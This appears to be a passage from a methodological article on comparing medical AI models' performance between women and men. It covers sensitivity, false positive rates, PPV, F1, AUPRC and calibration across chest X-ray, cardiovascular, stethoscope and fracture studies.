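To test whether differences between the sexes were larger than chance would produce, they resampled the test patients at random 1,000 times. They kept each patient's images together because treating images as independent produces too many false differences. They also corrected for the number of models tested, which varies because only some datasets had labels for all 13 findings.

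| Dataset | Source | Test X-rays | Models tested | Significant sex difference in AUROC | Significant sex difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 44,636 | 117 | 0 | 93 (79%) |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 29,318 | 117 | 0 | 55 (47%) |
| PadChest | Spain | 22,045 | 54 | 8 (15%) | 46 (85%) |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Vietnam | 3,000 | 90 | 0 | 36 (40%) |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | US National Institutes of Health | 25,596 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

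The AUROC differed significantly between the sexes in only one of the five datasets, for eight models. Seven of these detect an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was higher in women by 0.023 to 0.036. The eighth detects consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The false positive rate differed significantly in four datasets, and in two of those it differed for most of the models. The fifth, the NIH test set, showed no significant differences in false positive rate, but its X-rays come from only 2,797 patients, so the tests may have been too weak to find them.

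A lower false positive rate usually came with lower sensitivity, as expected if scores are shifted between the sexes. The same sex had the lower value for both rates in 102 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and in 87 in CheXpert. If the two rates were unrelated, this would happen in about 59. The counts combine models in which women had the lower rates with models in which men did, so the direction could differ between findings.

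The researchers' results by race show how large such a shift can be. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical model flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding and 50% of those with it for Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. Under the bell-curve assumption, the average case and non-case are 1.13 standard deviations apart for Hispanic or Latino patients and 1.11 for White patients, so the model would rank cases above non-cases nearly equally well in both groups. White patients' scores would be higher by a little over half a standard deviation, close to the shift in the invented cohort.

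Differences in age or in how staff took the X-ray do not seem to explain the sex differences in sensitivity and false positive rate. Sicker patients often have X-rays taken from the front with a portable machine, while others stand with their back to the X-ray source. When the researchers compared women and men within the same hospital, direction of view and age band, the average difference in AUROC was not significant in any of the 117 models. With each combination of these factors, the false positive rate still differed significantly in 101 to 107 models and sensitivity in 28 to 43. Sensitivity was probably significant in fewer models partly because most X-rays do not show a given finding, so fewer images are available to estimate it.

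The result for ranking changed when the hospitals were combined, with the AUROC differing significantly by sex in 28 of the 117 models. If the proportion of women varies by hospital, some of these differences may be between hospitals rather than between women and men. The combined test set is also larger, so smaller differences can reach significance. The results do not separate these explanations, and this uncertainty is a good reason to report each hospital's figures as well as the combined ones.

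The pattern was less consistent in other kinds of images. Among eight models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, sensitivity differed significantly between women and men in seven and the false positive rate did so in five, but AUROC did not differ significantly. Eight models that detect glaucoma from retinal images had no significant sex difference on any measure.

### How far the chest X-ray result reaches

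Lotfinia and colleagues stress that a non-significant difference may still be real. When they averaged the AUROC difference between women and men across hospitals, it typically had to exceed about 0.035 to be significant, even before the correction for testing many models. A real difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could therefore have gone undetected in many of the models. To show that the AUROCs are equal for practical purposes, a study would have to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and test whether the real one is smaller.

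The 117 models are also not independent, because they share the same test patients and each encoder supplies 13 of the models. Two encoders had also seen many of the test X-rays during development. Without those two, one average sex difference in AUROC, for lung lesions, became barely significant.

All the models are logistic regressions on frozen encoders, which the researchers did not adjust for the task. Many developers retrain the whole network, which could produce other differences between women and men. The researchers also chose the threshold for their study. A hospital might want 95% sensitivity for a collapsed lung and accept less for an old fracture, and the gap between the sexes would change with the threshold. The researchers recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether sex-specific thresholds would remove the differences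 without harming anyone.

### Earlier results for heart disease

Two earlier studies of heart disease reported lower sensitivity in women, but in both it takes some care to separate the effect of the model's ranking from the effect of the threshold. Straw and colleagues rebuilt published models that predict death in 299 people with heart failure. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and flagged anyone with a score of at least 0.5. They repeated the analysis 100 times, each time training on about 70% of the patients and testing on the rest.

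With all the inputs and the original training data, average sensitivity was 72% in men and 64% in women, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The false positive rate was 1.3 points higher in men, which was not a significant difference. With three other sets of inputs, sensitivity was 3.5 to 5.2 points higher in men and the false positive rate was 2.1 to 3.0 points higher. Higher scores in men would produce this pattern. Deaths were equally common in both sexes, so the gaps cannot be due to a lower death rate in women.

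The published AUROCs do not help test this explanation because they probably describe performance at the 0.5 threshold, not ranking across all thresholds. In nearly every experiment, the reported AUROC gap equals the average of the gaps in sensitivity and specificity, as happens when AUROC is calculated from the yes-or-no flags instead of the scores.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the P values suggest. Only 34 women in the dataset died, so each test set contained about ten of them. The 100 repetitions reuse the same patients, which makes the average more stable but adds no new women. The share of female cases the model missed had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across repetitions, more than twice the gap. In a second dataset, on coronary artery disease, the original models' sensitivity was also 11 to 13 points lower in women. This difference reversed when the researchers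 added artificial records to balance the sexes in training.

Sajeev, Champion and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Australian Adults at High Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Mortality*, studied a much larger group, about 46,000 adults from three Australian cohorts. They tested the 2008 Framingham score, an American formula that estimates ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. A ten-year risk of 20% or more counts as high. Because the study followed people for 15 years, they scaled the threshold up to 30%. During that time, 501 men (2.6%) and 481 women (1.8%) died of cardiovascular disease.

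| Framingham score, threshold of 30% | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.799 | 0.836 | −0.037 |
| Sensitivity | 66.3% | 15.6% | +50.7 points |
| False positive rate | 20.7% | 1.5% | +19.2 points |
| PPV | 8.0% | 15.7% | −7.7 points |

The score had a slightly higher AUROC in women than in men, but it flagged only 75 of the 481 women who died, compared with 333 of the 501 men. Under the bell-curve assumption, this gap is equivalent to women scoring about 1.4 standard deviations lower than men with the same outcome. PPV was higher in women, even though death was rarer among them, because the few women above such a high threshold were at unusually high risk. An auditor who looked only at AUROC and PPV would have concluded that the score worked better for women.

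Sajeev and colleagues also trained machine-learning models on the same inputs, and sensitivity in women rose to as much as 83%. Most of that gain probably came from the change in threshold. The researchers kept the Framingham threshold at 30% but used the new models' ROC curves to choose thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity. Logistic regression, one of the two models with the highest sensitivity in women, had a false positive rate in women of 21%, compared with 1.5% for Framingham, but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.871 compared with 0.836). If the Framingham scores of women who died and women who survived followed bell curves of equal width, lowering the Framingham threshold to give the same 21% false positive rate would have flagged about 72% of the women who died.

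The threshold in this study applies to the Framingham score, which estimates the risk of both fatal and non-fatal disease, but the researchers counted only deaths because at least one cohort lacked data on non-fatal events. They also used the original formula without adjusting it to Australian disease rates. The sensitivity figures therefore do not show how many heart attacks and strokes the score would have predicted in each sex.

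Australia has since replaced the formula. *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia* (Brown, Banks and colleagues, 2023) assessed equations from other countries' guidelines against eight criteria, including whether they used contemporary data. The 2023 guideline adopted AusCVDRisk, which *Integration of lipidomic and polygenic risk scores* (Dakic, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a New Zealand equation recalibrated for Australia. Sajeev and colleagues' comparison is therefore evidence about how thresholds behave, but not about current Australian practice.

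A later, larger study, *Sex inequalities in cardiovascular risk prediction* (Elliott, Bodinier and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern in other formulas. It used data on 121,724 men and 182,632 women in UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers. Over a median of 12 years, 9.8% of the men and 5.0% of the women had a fatal or non-fatal cardiovascular event. The researchers recalibrated two formulas to these data and tested them on participants they had set aside. They used the threshold at which each country's guidelines recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol.

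| Formula and threshold for ten-year risk | AUROC in men | AUROC in women | Sensitivity in men | Sensitivity in women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cohort equations (US), 7.5% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 65.1% | 24.0% |
| QRISK3 (UK), 10% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 53.7% | 16.8% |

This study addresses two of the main doubts about the Australian one by including non-fatal events and using recalibrated formulas. Sensitivity in women was still less than half that in men, and specificity was correspondingly higher in women. The study's own model, with predictors chosen separately for each sex, narrowed the gap only a little, with a sensitivity of 68.2% in men and 33.4% in women at the 7.5% threshold.

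The difference persisted even with a lower threshold for women. At a threshold of 5%, the American formula flagged 50.1% of the women who later had an event and, calculated from the published counts, 25% of those who did not. In men at 7.5%, the figures were 65.1% and 40%. Elliott and colleagues conclude that guideline writers should consider sex-specific thresholds. The argument for a shared threshold is that a woman and a man with the same predicted risk receive the same advice. In these data, however, about three-quarters of the women who later had an event were below the American threshold of 7.5%, compared with about a third of the men.

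## Why positive predictive value and F1 fall where the outcome is rarer

In the invented cohort, sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in women and men, so the differences in positive predictive value and F1 come entirely from prevalence. Among flagged patients, 47% of men and 25% of women have the event, a gap of 22 percentage points. F1 is 0.59 in men and 0.38 in women.

### From error rates to PPV

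Among 1,000 men in the cohort, 100 have the event, and the model flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900. Among 1,000 women, 40 have the event, and the model flags 32 of them and 96 of the other 960. The number of false positives is nearly the same, but the women have far fewer true positives, so a larger share of the flagged women are false positives.

If π is the prevalence, the true positives make up π × sensitivity of all patients and the false positives make up (1 − π) × false positive rate. PPV is the true positives divided by all the flags:

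PPV = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

For men this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 47%, and for women 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096) = 25%.

The same relation is simpler in odds. The odds of the event among flagged patients equal the odds among all patients multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [π / (1 − π)] × [sensitivity / false positive rate]

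The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 in both sexes. In men, a flag raises the odds of the outcome from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a PPV of 8/17, or 47%. In women, it raises the odds from 1:24 to 8:24, which is a PPV of 8/32, or 25%. A flag is equally strong evidence in both sexes, but the PPV is lower in women because their risk before the flag is lower.

The size of the gap in percentage points is a poor guide to anything about the model. With prevalences of 10% and 4%, it depends on the likelihood ratio in a way that is hard to guess:

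| Likelihood ratio, same in both sexes | PPV in men | PPV in women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a useless model) | 10% | 4% | +6 |
| 2 | 18% | 8% | +10 |
| 8 | 47% | 25% | +22 |
| 15 | 63% | 38% | +24 |
| 100 | 92% | 81% | +11 |

Raising the model's likelihood ratio from 2 to 8 doubles the gap in positive predictive value between men and women, although the value rises for women too. In every row, the odds of the event among flagged patients are 2.7 times as high in men as in women, the same ratio as among all patients.

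PPV can be higher in the sex with fewer events if the likelihood ratio is high enough in that sex. In the Australian test of the Framingham score, the likelihood ratio was about 10 in women and 3 in men, so PPV was higher in women despite their lower death rate.

Lower prevalence makes a flag less reliable in women, but it also makes the absence of a flag more reliable. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event, is 1,620/1,660 = 97.6% in men and 864/872 = 99.1% in women.

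### F1 as a function of prevalence

F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the number of flagged patients plus the number of cases. Writing each of these as a share of all patients gives

F1 = 2π × sensitivity / [π × (1 + sensitivity) + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

For men this is 0.16 / 0.27 = 0.59, and for women it is 0.064 / 0.168 = 0.38. The table shows how a model with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate performs as the event becomes more common.

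| Prevalence | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.14 |
| 4% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 47% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 89% | 0.84 |

Readers cannot judge whether an F1 of 0.38 is poor or 0.84 is good without knowing the prevalence. Even a rule that flags everyone has an F1 of 0.18 in the men and 0.08 in the women, because its F1 is 2π / (1 + π), where π is the prevalence.

### The Eko stethoscope

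The effect appears in real patients tested with a digital stethoscope made by Eko Health. The device records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) for 15 seconds. Neural networks then estimate the chance that the patient's ejection fraction is 40% or less. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. People with a value this low need treatment, but many don't know they have it.

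In *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, Guo, Pressman and colleagues (2025) tested the software on 2,960 adults in four American health networks who were due to have an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures ejection fraction directly. The developers had already set the threshold using other patients, at the value that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

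| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,451 | 1,509 | |
| Low ejection fraction | 140 (9.6%) | 70 (4.6%) | +5.0 points |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 79.5% (71.0 to 86.4) | 73.8% (60.9 to 84.2) | +5.7 points |
| False positive rate | 25.6% (23.2 to 28.2) | 18.1% (16.1 to 20.3) | +7.5 points |
| PPV | 23.5% (19.4 to 28.0) | 15.8% (11.8 to 20.6) | +7.7 points |
| Negative predictive value | 97.3% (96.1 to 98.3) | 98.5% (97.6 to 99.2) | −1.2 points |
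| Positive likelihood ratio | 3.1 | 4.1 | −1.0 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.26 | +0.10 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures, which imply that the software flagged 93 of 117 men and 45 of 61 women who had a low ejection fraction and a usable recording, and wrongly flagged 303 men and 240 women. From these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV gap is roughly +2 to +14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

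A flag is stronger evidence of a low ejection fraction in a woman than in a man, because women's likelihood ratio was 1.3 times men's (interval about 1.04 to 1.65). PPV was still lower in women because their odds of having the condition were less than half the men's. An auditor who compared only PPV or F1 would conclude that the software works less well in women.

Under the bell-curve assumption, the software separates cases from non-cases only slightly better in women than in men, despite the higher likelihood ratio in women. The average case and non-case are 1.55 standard deviations apart in women and 1.48 in men, which corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.86 and 0.85. Sensitivity and the false positive rate were both lower in women, as happens when one group's scores are lower relative to a shared threshold. If the women's threshold were lowered until their false positive rate matched the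 men's, their likelihood ratio would be about 3.2, almost the same as the men's.

The software could not assess about 9% of the recordings because the ECG quality was too poor. These included recordings from 32 of the 210 patients with a low ejection fraction, and the sensitivity figures exclude those patients. Counting them as missed cases would give a sensitivity of 66% in men and 64% in women.

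Nine of the study's 17 authors work for Eko and own shares in it, and they developed the algorithm, collated the data analysis and helped write the paper. The FDA had cleared the software on Eko's application in March 2024. The comparison by sex was exploratory, one of several subgroup analyses. The specificities in the paper's text, 73.6% in men and 81.8% in women, differ slightly from those in its table, but the table's figures match the total of 543 false positives that the paper reports elsewhere.

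### Comparing PPV at a common prevalence

To remove the effect of prevalence, an auditor can work out what PPV would be if the event were equally common in both sexes. This takes each sex's own sensitivity and false positive rate and puts the same value of π into the formula for both. If a paper gives only PPV and prevalence, the odds form is enough:

odds of PPV at the new prevalence = odds of the observed PPV × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old one)

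For women in the invented cohort, moving from 4% to the men's 10% gives (1/3) × (1/9) / (1/24) = 8/9. That is a PPV of 47%, so the gap disappears. For the Eko software, the gap changes sign:

| Prevalence used for both sexes | PPV in men | PPV in women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.8% | 11.2% | −2.4 |
| 4.6% (as in the women enrolled) | 13.1% | 16.5% | −3.4 |
| 9.6% (as in the men enrolled) | 24.9% | 30.3% | −5.4 |

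At the men's prevalence, women's PPV would be about 30%, nearly twice the observed 15.8%. (The values at 4.6% for women and 9.6% for men are slightly above the observed ones because the condition was a little rarer among patients with usable recordings.)

The choice of a shared prevalence for both sexes affects the size of the PPV gap but not its direction, since the sex with the higher likelihood ratio always has the higher PPV. For F1, the choice can also change which sex scores higher. At a shared prevalence of 9.6%, the Eko software's F1 would be 0.38 in men and 0.43 in women, but at 50% it would be slightly higher in men. When the event is common, false positives affect F1 less and the men's higher sensitivity affects it more.

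This calculation assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate would stay the same if prevalence changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) formally studies this situation, in which the share of people with the outcome changes within each group while other aspects of the distribution remain stable. The model then flags a different share of patients, but its error rates stay the same. In practice, a clinic with more cases often has more severe cases, which may be easier to detect. A standardised PPV can therefore be used to compare the sexes within one study, but it is only a rough forecast of PPV elsewhere.

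Some studies report a PPV that can't be used until it is corrected for prevalence. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) tests models for type 2 diabetes on equal numbers of people with and without it, and cautions that the resulting PPV may be optimistic because about 11.6% of Americans have the disease. A model with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate would have a PPV of 89% in such a sample and 51% at the real prevalence. If researchers balance cases and non-cases in this way within each sex, the results will not show the difference in PPV that unequal prevalence would cause in practice.

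Regulatory files on ejection fraction software show that raw PPV can mislead when the patients differ. Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA summaries, gives results for the Eko software in the 2,960 American patients combined with 496 from India. Sensitivity and specificity were both slightly lower than in the American patients alone, at 74.7% and 77.5%, but PPV rose from 20.3% to 25.7% because the condition was more common in the combined group. Its prevalence was 9.9% instead of 7.1%, which means that about a quarter of the Indian patients had it.

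Comparisons between products have the same problem. Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm* reports a sensitivity of 84.5%, a specificity of 83.6% and a PPV of 30.5% for that tool. Innolitics' *Bunkerhill ECG-EF* reports 82.7%, 83.2% and 37.2% for the competing Bunkerhill tool. The Bunkerhill tool has the higher PPV despite a slightly lower likelihood ratio (4.9 against 5.2), because low ejection fraction was more common among its test patients (about 11% against about 8%, as implied by these figures).

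### Fracture prediction, where the event is rarer in men

When men have fewer events, they are the ones with the lower PPV. In *Introducing FREM_ML*, Rietz, Brønd and colleagues (2025) used Danish national registers to predict who would break a hip, forearm, upper arm or vertebra within a year. They included 2.4 million people aged 45 or over with no previous diagnosis or treatment of osteoporosis. In 2022, 15,031 women (1.3%) and 7,011 men (0.6%) had such a fracture.

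The main model covers both sexes, but the researchers also trained a separate model for each sex, each with its own threshold. They set aside a fifth of the population and tested these models on it.

| Separate models | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.75 (0.73 to 0.76) | 0.73 (0.72 to 0.74) | +0.02 |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 62% | +1 point |
| Specificity | 76% | 72% | +4 points |
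| PPV | 1.5% | 2.7% | −1.2 points |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 2.6 | 2.2 | +0.4 |

The men's model did at least as well as the women's on every measure except PPV. About 1.5% of flagged men had a fracture within the year, compared with 2.7% of flagged women. If fractures were as common in men as in women, the men's PPV would be about 3.2%, higher than the women's.

These figures compare two models, so they do not show how one model performs in two groups. Any difference could come from the patients, the inputs (378 in the men's model and 412 in the women's) or the thresholds. Rietz and colleagues describe prediction as poorer in men. They suggest that a single model trained on both sexes may fit women better because women have more fractures, and that men see doctors less often, so the registers hold less information about them. Those may be problems for the combined model, but apart from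 the lower PPV, the separate models show little sign of poorer prediction in men.

The combined model's scores also differed considerably between women and men. The threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity in the test data was 0.59 for women and 0.39 for men. The researchers first used a shared threshold of 0.49, which is therefore low for women and high for men.

### Why the raw value still matters to a flagged patient

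A standardised PPV helps an auditor judge the model, but it doesn't give a patient's actual risk. A woman whom the Eko software flags has about a 16% chance of a low ejection fraction. That chance would be 30% if the condition were as common in women as in men, but knowing this doesn't help her. Van Calster and colleagues call PPV more clinically relevant than sensitivity because the doctor knows about the flag but not yet about the outcome.

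The raw PPV also shows how much work a clinic must do to find each case. With the Eko software, a hospital would scan on average 4.3 flagged men or 6.3 flagged women (1 / PPV) to find one case. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in British general practice in which clinicians used an AI stethoscope in 12,725 patient examinations. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* adds that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it when checked with a blood test or scan, which could cause needless anxiety and further tests.

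How much a low PPV matters depends on what happens to the people a model flags. In the Danish study, they would have a bone density scan, which is quick and low-risk, so a PPV of 1.5% might be tolerable, but it would be too low for a model that sent people for surgery. People with false positive results also may not be healthy. About a quarter of the Eko software's false positives had an ejection fraction of 41% to 49%, just above the cut-off, and 63% had an abnormal heart rhythm, a pacemaker or an abnormality in how electrical signals travel through the heart.

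A hospital could raise women's PPV by raising their threshold, but it would then miss more women who have the event. In the invented cohort, under the bell-curve assumption, raising women's PPV to 47% would cut their sensitivity from 80% to about 58%.

### AUPRC has a different baseline in each sex

Prevalence also affects AUPRC, because PPV is one axis of the precision-recall curve. A model that assigns scores at random flags cases and non-cases at the same rate, so its PPV equals the prevalence at every threshold, and its AUPRC equals the prevalence too. In the invented cohort, this baseline AUPRC is 0.10 for men and 0.04 for women, whereas the baseline AUROC is 0.5 for both.

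If scores in the cohort follow bell curves, AUPRC is about 0.70 in men and 0.55 in women, even though AUROC is 0.93 in both. Dividing each AUPRC by its baseline makes the model look better in women instead, at 14 times the baseline compared with 7 times in men, so it does not make the comparison fair.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance between patient groups, advise against comparing AUPRC or F1 between groups with different prevalence. They offer an alternative developed by Flach and colleagues, which replaces PPV with precision gain:

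precision gain = (PPV − π) / [(1 − π) × PPV]

In the invented cohort, precision gain is 0.875 in both sexes. The formula simplifies to one minus the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so it no longer includes prevalence. However, the curve also replaces sensitivity with a recall gain of the same form, which still depends on prevalence. At the same 80% sensitivity, recall gain is 0.97 in men and 0.99 in women. The area under the new curve therefore depends less on prevalence than AUPRC does, but still depends on it to some extent.

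Sutariya and Petersen also found that the area is undefined if the share of all cases that have the highest score exceeds the prevalence. With 40 female cases and a prevalence of 4%, this happens if just two cases tie for the highest score, since 2/40 is 5%. The toolbox offers a partial area for such data.

### How AUPRC can favour the sex with more events

Developers also use AUPRC to choose between versions of a model, usually calculating it for all patients together. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that this choice can favour the group with the higher prevalence. Their argument starts from two formulas, in which t is the score of a randomly chosen case, FPR(t) is the false positive rate at that score, and E is the average over cases:

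AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / share of patients scoring above t]

The formulas differ in the factor 1 − π, which is fixed for a given dataset, and in the division by the share of patients scoring above t. That share is small at high scores, so a false positive near the top of the list lowers AUPRC more than one further down, whereas its position makes no difference to AUROC.

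To see how large the effect can be, suppose a model ranks eight patients, two of them cases, from the highest score to the lowest. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a non-case placed directly above a case. This list has one mistake near the top and one lower down. AUPRC here is the average of the PPVs at each case's position, a common way to calculate it.

| Ranking (C = case, n = non-case) | AUROC | AUPRC |
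|---|---|---|
| n C n n n C n n | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C n n n n C n n (upper mistake corrected) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| n C n n C n n n (lower mistake corrected) | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Correcting either mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but correcting the upper one raises AUPRC by 0.25, compared with only 0.03 for the lower one.

If the list mixes women and men, the event is much rarer in women, and the model's predicted risks are correct for women, then few women have high scores and men fill the top of the list. The corrections that raise AUPRC most then involve only men. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as prevalence in the lower-prevalence group approaches zero, the probability that the correction that raises AUPRC most involves only the other group approaches 1.

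The theorem describes a limit and requires perfect calibration in the lower-prevalence group. It does not give the size of the effect at prevalences of 10% and 4%. To test less extreme conditions, the researchers simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly changed the ranking in whichever way most improved AUPRC or AUROC. When they improved AUROC, both groups benefited about equally. When they improved AUPRC, the higher-prevalence group benefited more, and in one version the other group's AUROC fell. However, each simulated group had only 100 or 200 members, so the lower-prevalence group had about one or two cases per dataset. Averaging over 20 datasets helps, but that is still very few cases for measuring the group's AUROC.

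The results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets, one of them from hospitals, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a higher overall AUPRC also had a larger AUROC gap in favour of the higher-prevalence group, and whether this link was stronger than the one for overall AUROC. The findings were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the link grew stronger as the prevalences moved apart, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons. The prevalence ratios were all well below the simulation's ratio of five. For the invented cohort, with a ratio of 2.5, the theorem is a good reason to check each sex separately when choosing a model by AUPRC, but it is not proof that the choice will harm women.

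*Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) calls the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) particularly informative for rare abnormalities and uses AUPRC on validation data to choose which classifier to test. If an abnormality is much more common in men, this method could choose a classifier that ranks patients well only among men over one that ranks them well in both sexes.

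### The dispute over AUPRC and F1

A model can have a high AUROC and still produce many false alarms. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) attributes this to the false positive rate, which can stay low even when false positives are numerous because its denominator is all the non-cases. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which uses both AUPRC and F1 to test a method for detecting rare events, cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier for the related argument that a large improvement in finding rare events may hardly change AUROC.

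McDermott and colleagues reply that a measure used to choose a model should be judged by which improvements raise it, not by how high or low its values are. By that standard, AUPRC suits tasks in which false positives are very costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. It suits cancer screening poorly, because the cases that screening misses have low scores, and correcting errors among low scores barely changes AUPRC. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC for rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

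Van Calster and colleagues object to AUPRC and F1 because neither uses true negatives directly. In medicine, a true negative is usually a patient spared an unnecessary test or operation, which is a benefit worth counting. They accept that true negatives can be hard to define in some tasks, such as marking lesions on an image, and make no claim about those tasks.

They also note that F1 changes if someone swaps the labels so that the model predicts the absence of the event. In the invented cohort, the swap raises F1 from 0.59 to 0.936 in men and from 0.38 to 0.943 in women. The gap (men minus women) goes from +0.21 to −0.007, although the model flags the same people.

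Recalibrating the ADNEX ovarian cancer model moved F1 in the wrong direction. The model's predicted risks were too low in the study data, so recalibration adjusted them to match how often cancer occurred. The model then flagged more women at the 10% threshold.

| ADNEX at a 10% threshold | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
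| PPV | 71.6% | 61.4% |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The percentages imply 13 more cancers found and 105 more benign tumours flagged, or about eight false positives per extra cancer. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false positives per extra cancer, so the change was slightly worthwhile, as the small rise in net benefit indicates. F1 fell sharply because it does not use the trade-off the clinicians chose.

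F1 implies a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms that differs between the sexes. Flagging one more patient with a risk of p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. In the invented cohort, flagging another man would raise the men's F1 only if his risk were above 30%, whereas the cut-off for a woman would be 19%. A developer who tuned the threshold separately in each sex to maximise F1 would therefore apply different standards to women and men without having decided to.

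*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, evaluates 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should have its best expected value when the predicted risks are correct, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the harms of errors. F1 is the only measure that fails both criteria, while AUPRC fails the second.

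PPV and sensitivity fail the first criterion when used alone, but Van Calster and colleagues accept them as descriptions if they are reported in pairs (PPV with negative predictive value, and sensitivity with specificity). In a comparison by sex, these pairs also address the concern behind using AUPRC. At the threshold a hospital uses, a PPV of 25% in women means that three in four flags are false alarms. Because sensitivity and specificity are the same in women and men, the gap in PPV comes from the difference in prevalence.

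## Calibration and clinical benefit in women and men

PPV describes all flagged patients together, but a doctor usually has to interpret one patient's predicted risk. If a model gives a woman a risk of 15%, the doctor needs to know whether the model is calibrated in women, that is, whether about 15 of every 100 women with that prediction have the event. A model can be calibrated in men but not in women even if its AUROC is the same in both.

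### Checking calibration in each sex

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, the number of cases divided by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means the predictions are too low on average, and a ratio below 1 means they are too high. The calibration intercept measures the same error in log odds. It is the amount an analyst would have to add to every patient's predicted log odds to make the predicted risks sum to the number of cases, so 0 is ideal.

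The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread out correctly. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted log odds. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with estimates too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. A calibration curve plots the observed share of cases against the predicted risk, and for a calibrated model it follows the diagonal.

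Suppose a model sorts 1,000 women into three risk bands:

| Predicted risk | Women | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 12 | 2% |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 15 | 5% |
| 19% | 100 | 19 | 13 | 13% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 4% |

The O:E ratio is 1.00 and the intercept is 0, so predicted and observed risks match on average. But the slope is 0.63, which means the predictions are too extreme. At a threshold of 15%, a hospital would flag the 100 women in the top band, although their actual risk is below the threshold.

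ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, instead underestimated risk. Van Calster and colleagues report an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29), so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The calibration slope was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of predicted risks was about right, and almost the whole calibration curve lay above the diagonal. They advise against judging calibration by a significance test, because a poorly calibrated model can pass when the sample is small. In a comparison by sex, the model would pass more easily in the smaller group.

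A well-known example of miscalibration by sex comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that in data from a Florida county, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Leaving sex out of a model can therefore make its predictions too high for the sex in which the event is rarer.

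Calibration matters most near the decision threshold, because errors elsewhere rarely change who is flagged. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) examines MELD, a score that predicts death from end-stage liver disease, in records from Stanford. Patients who score below 15 have the lowest priority for a liver transplant, and hospitals typically do not put them on the waiting list. In this group, 1.21% of men and 2.07% of women died, a difference (men minus women) of −0.86 percentage points. The paper gives a P value below 0.001, but its separate confidence intervals for men (0.45% to 2.08%) and women (0.78% to 3.64%) imply an interval for the difference of roughly −2.5 to +0.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

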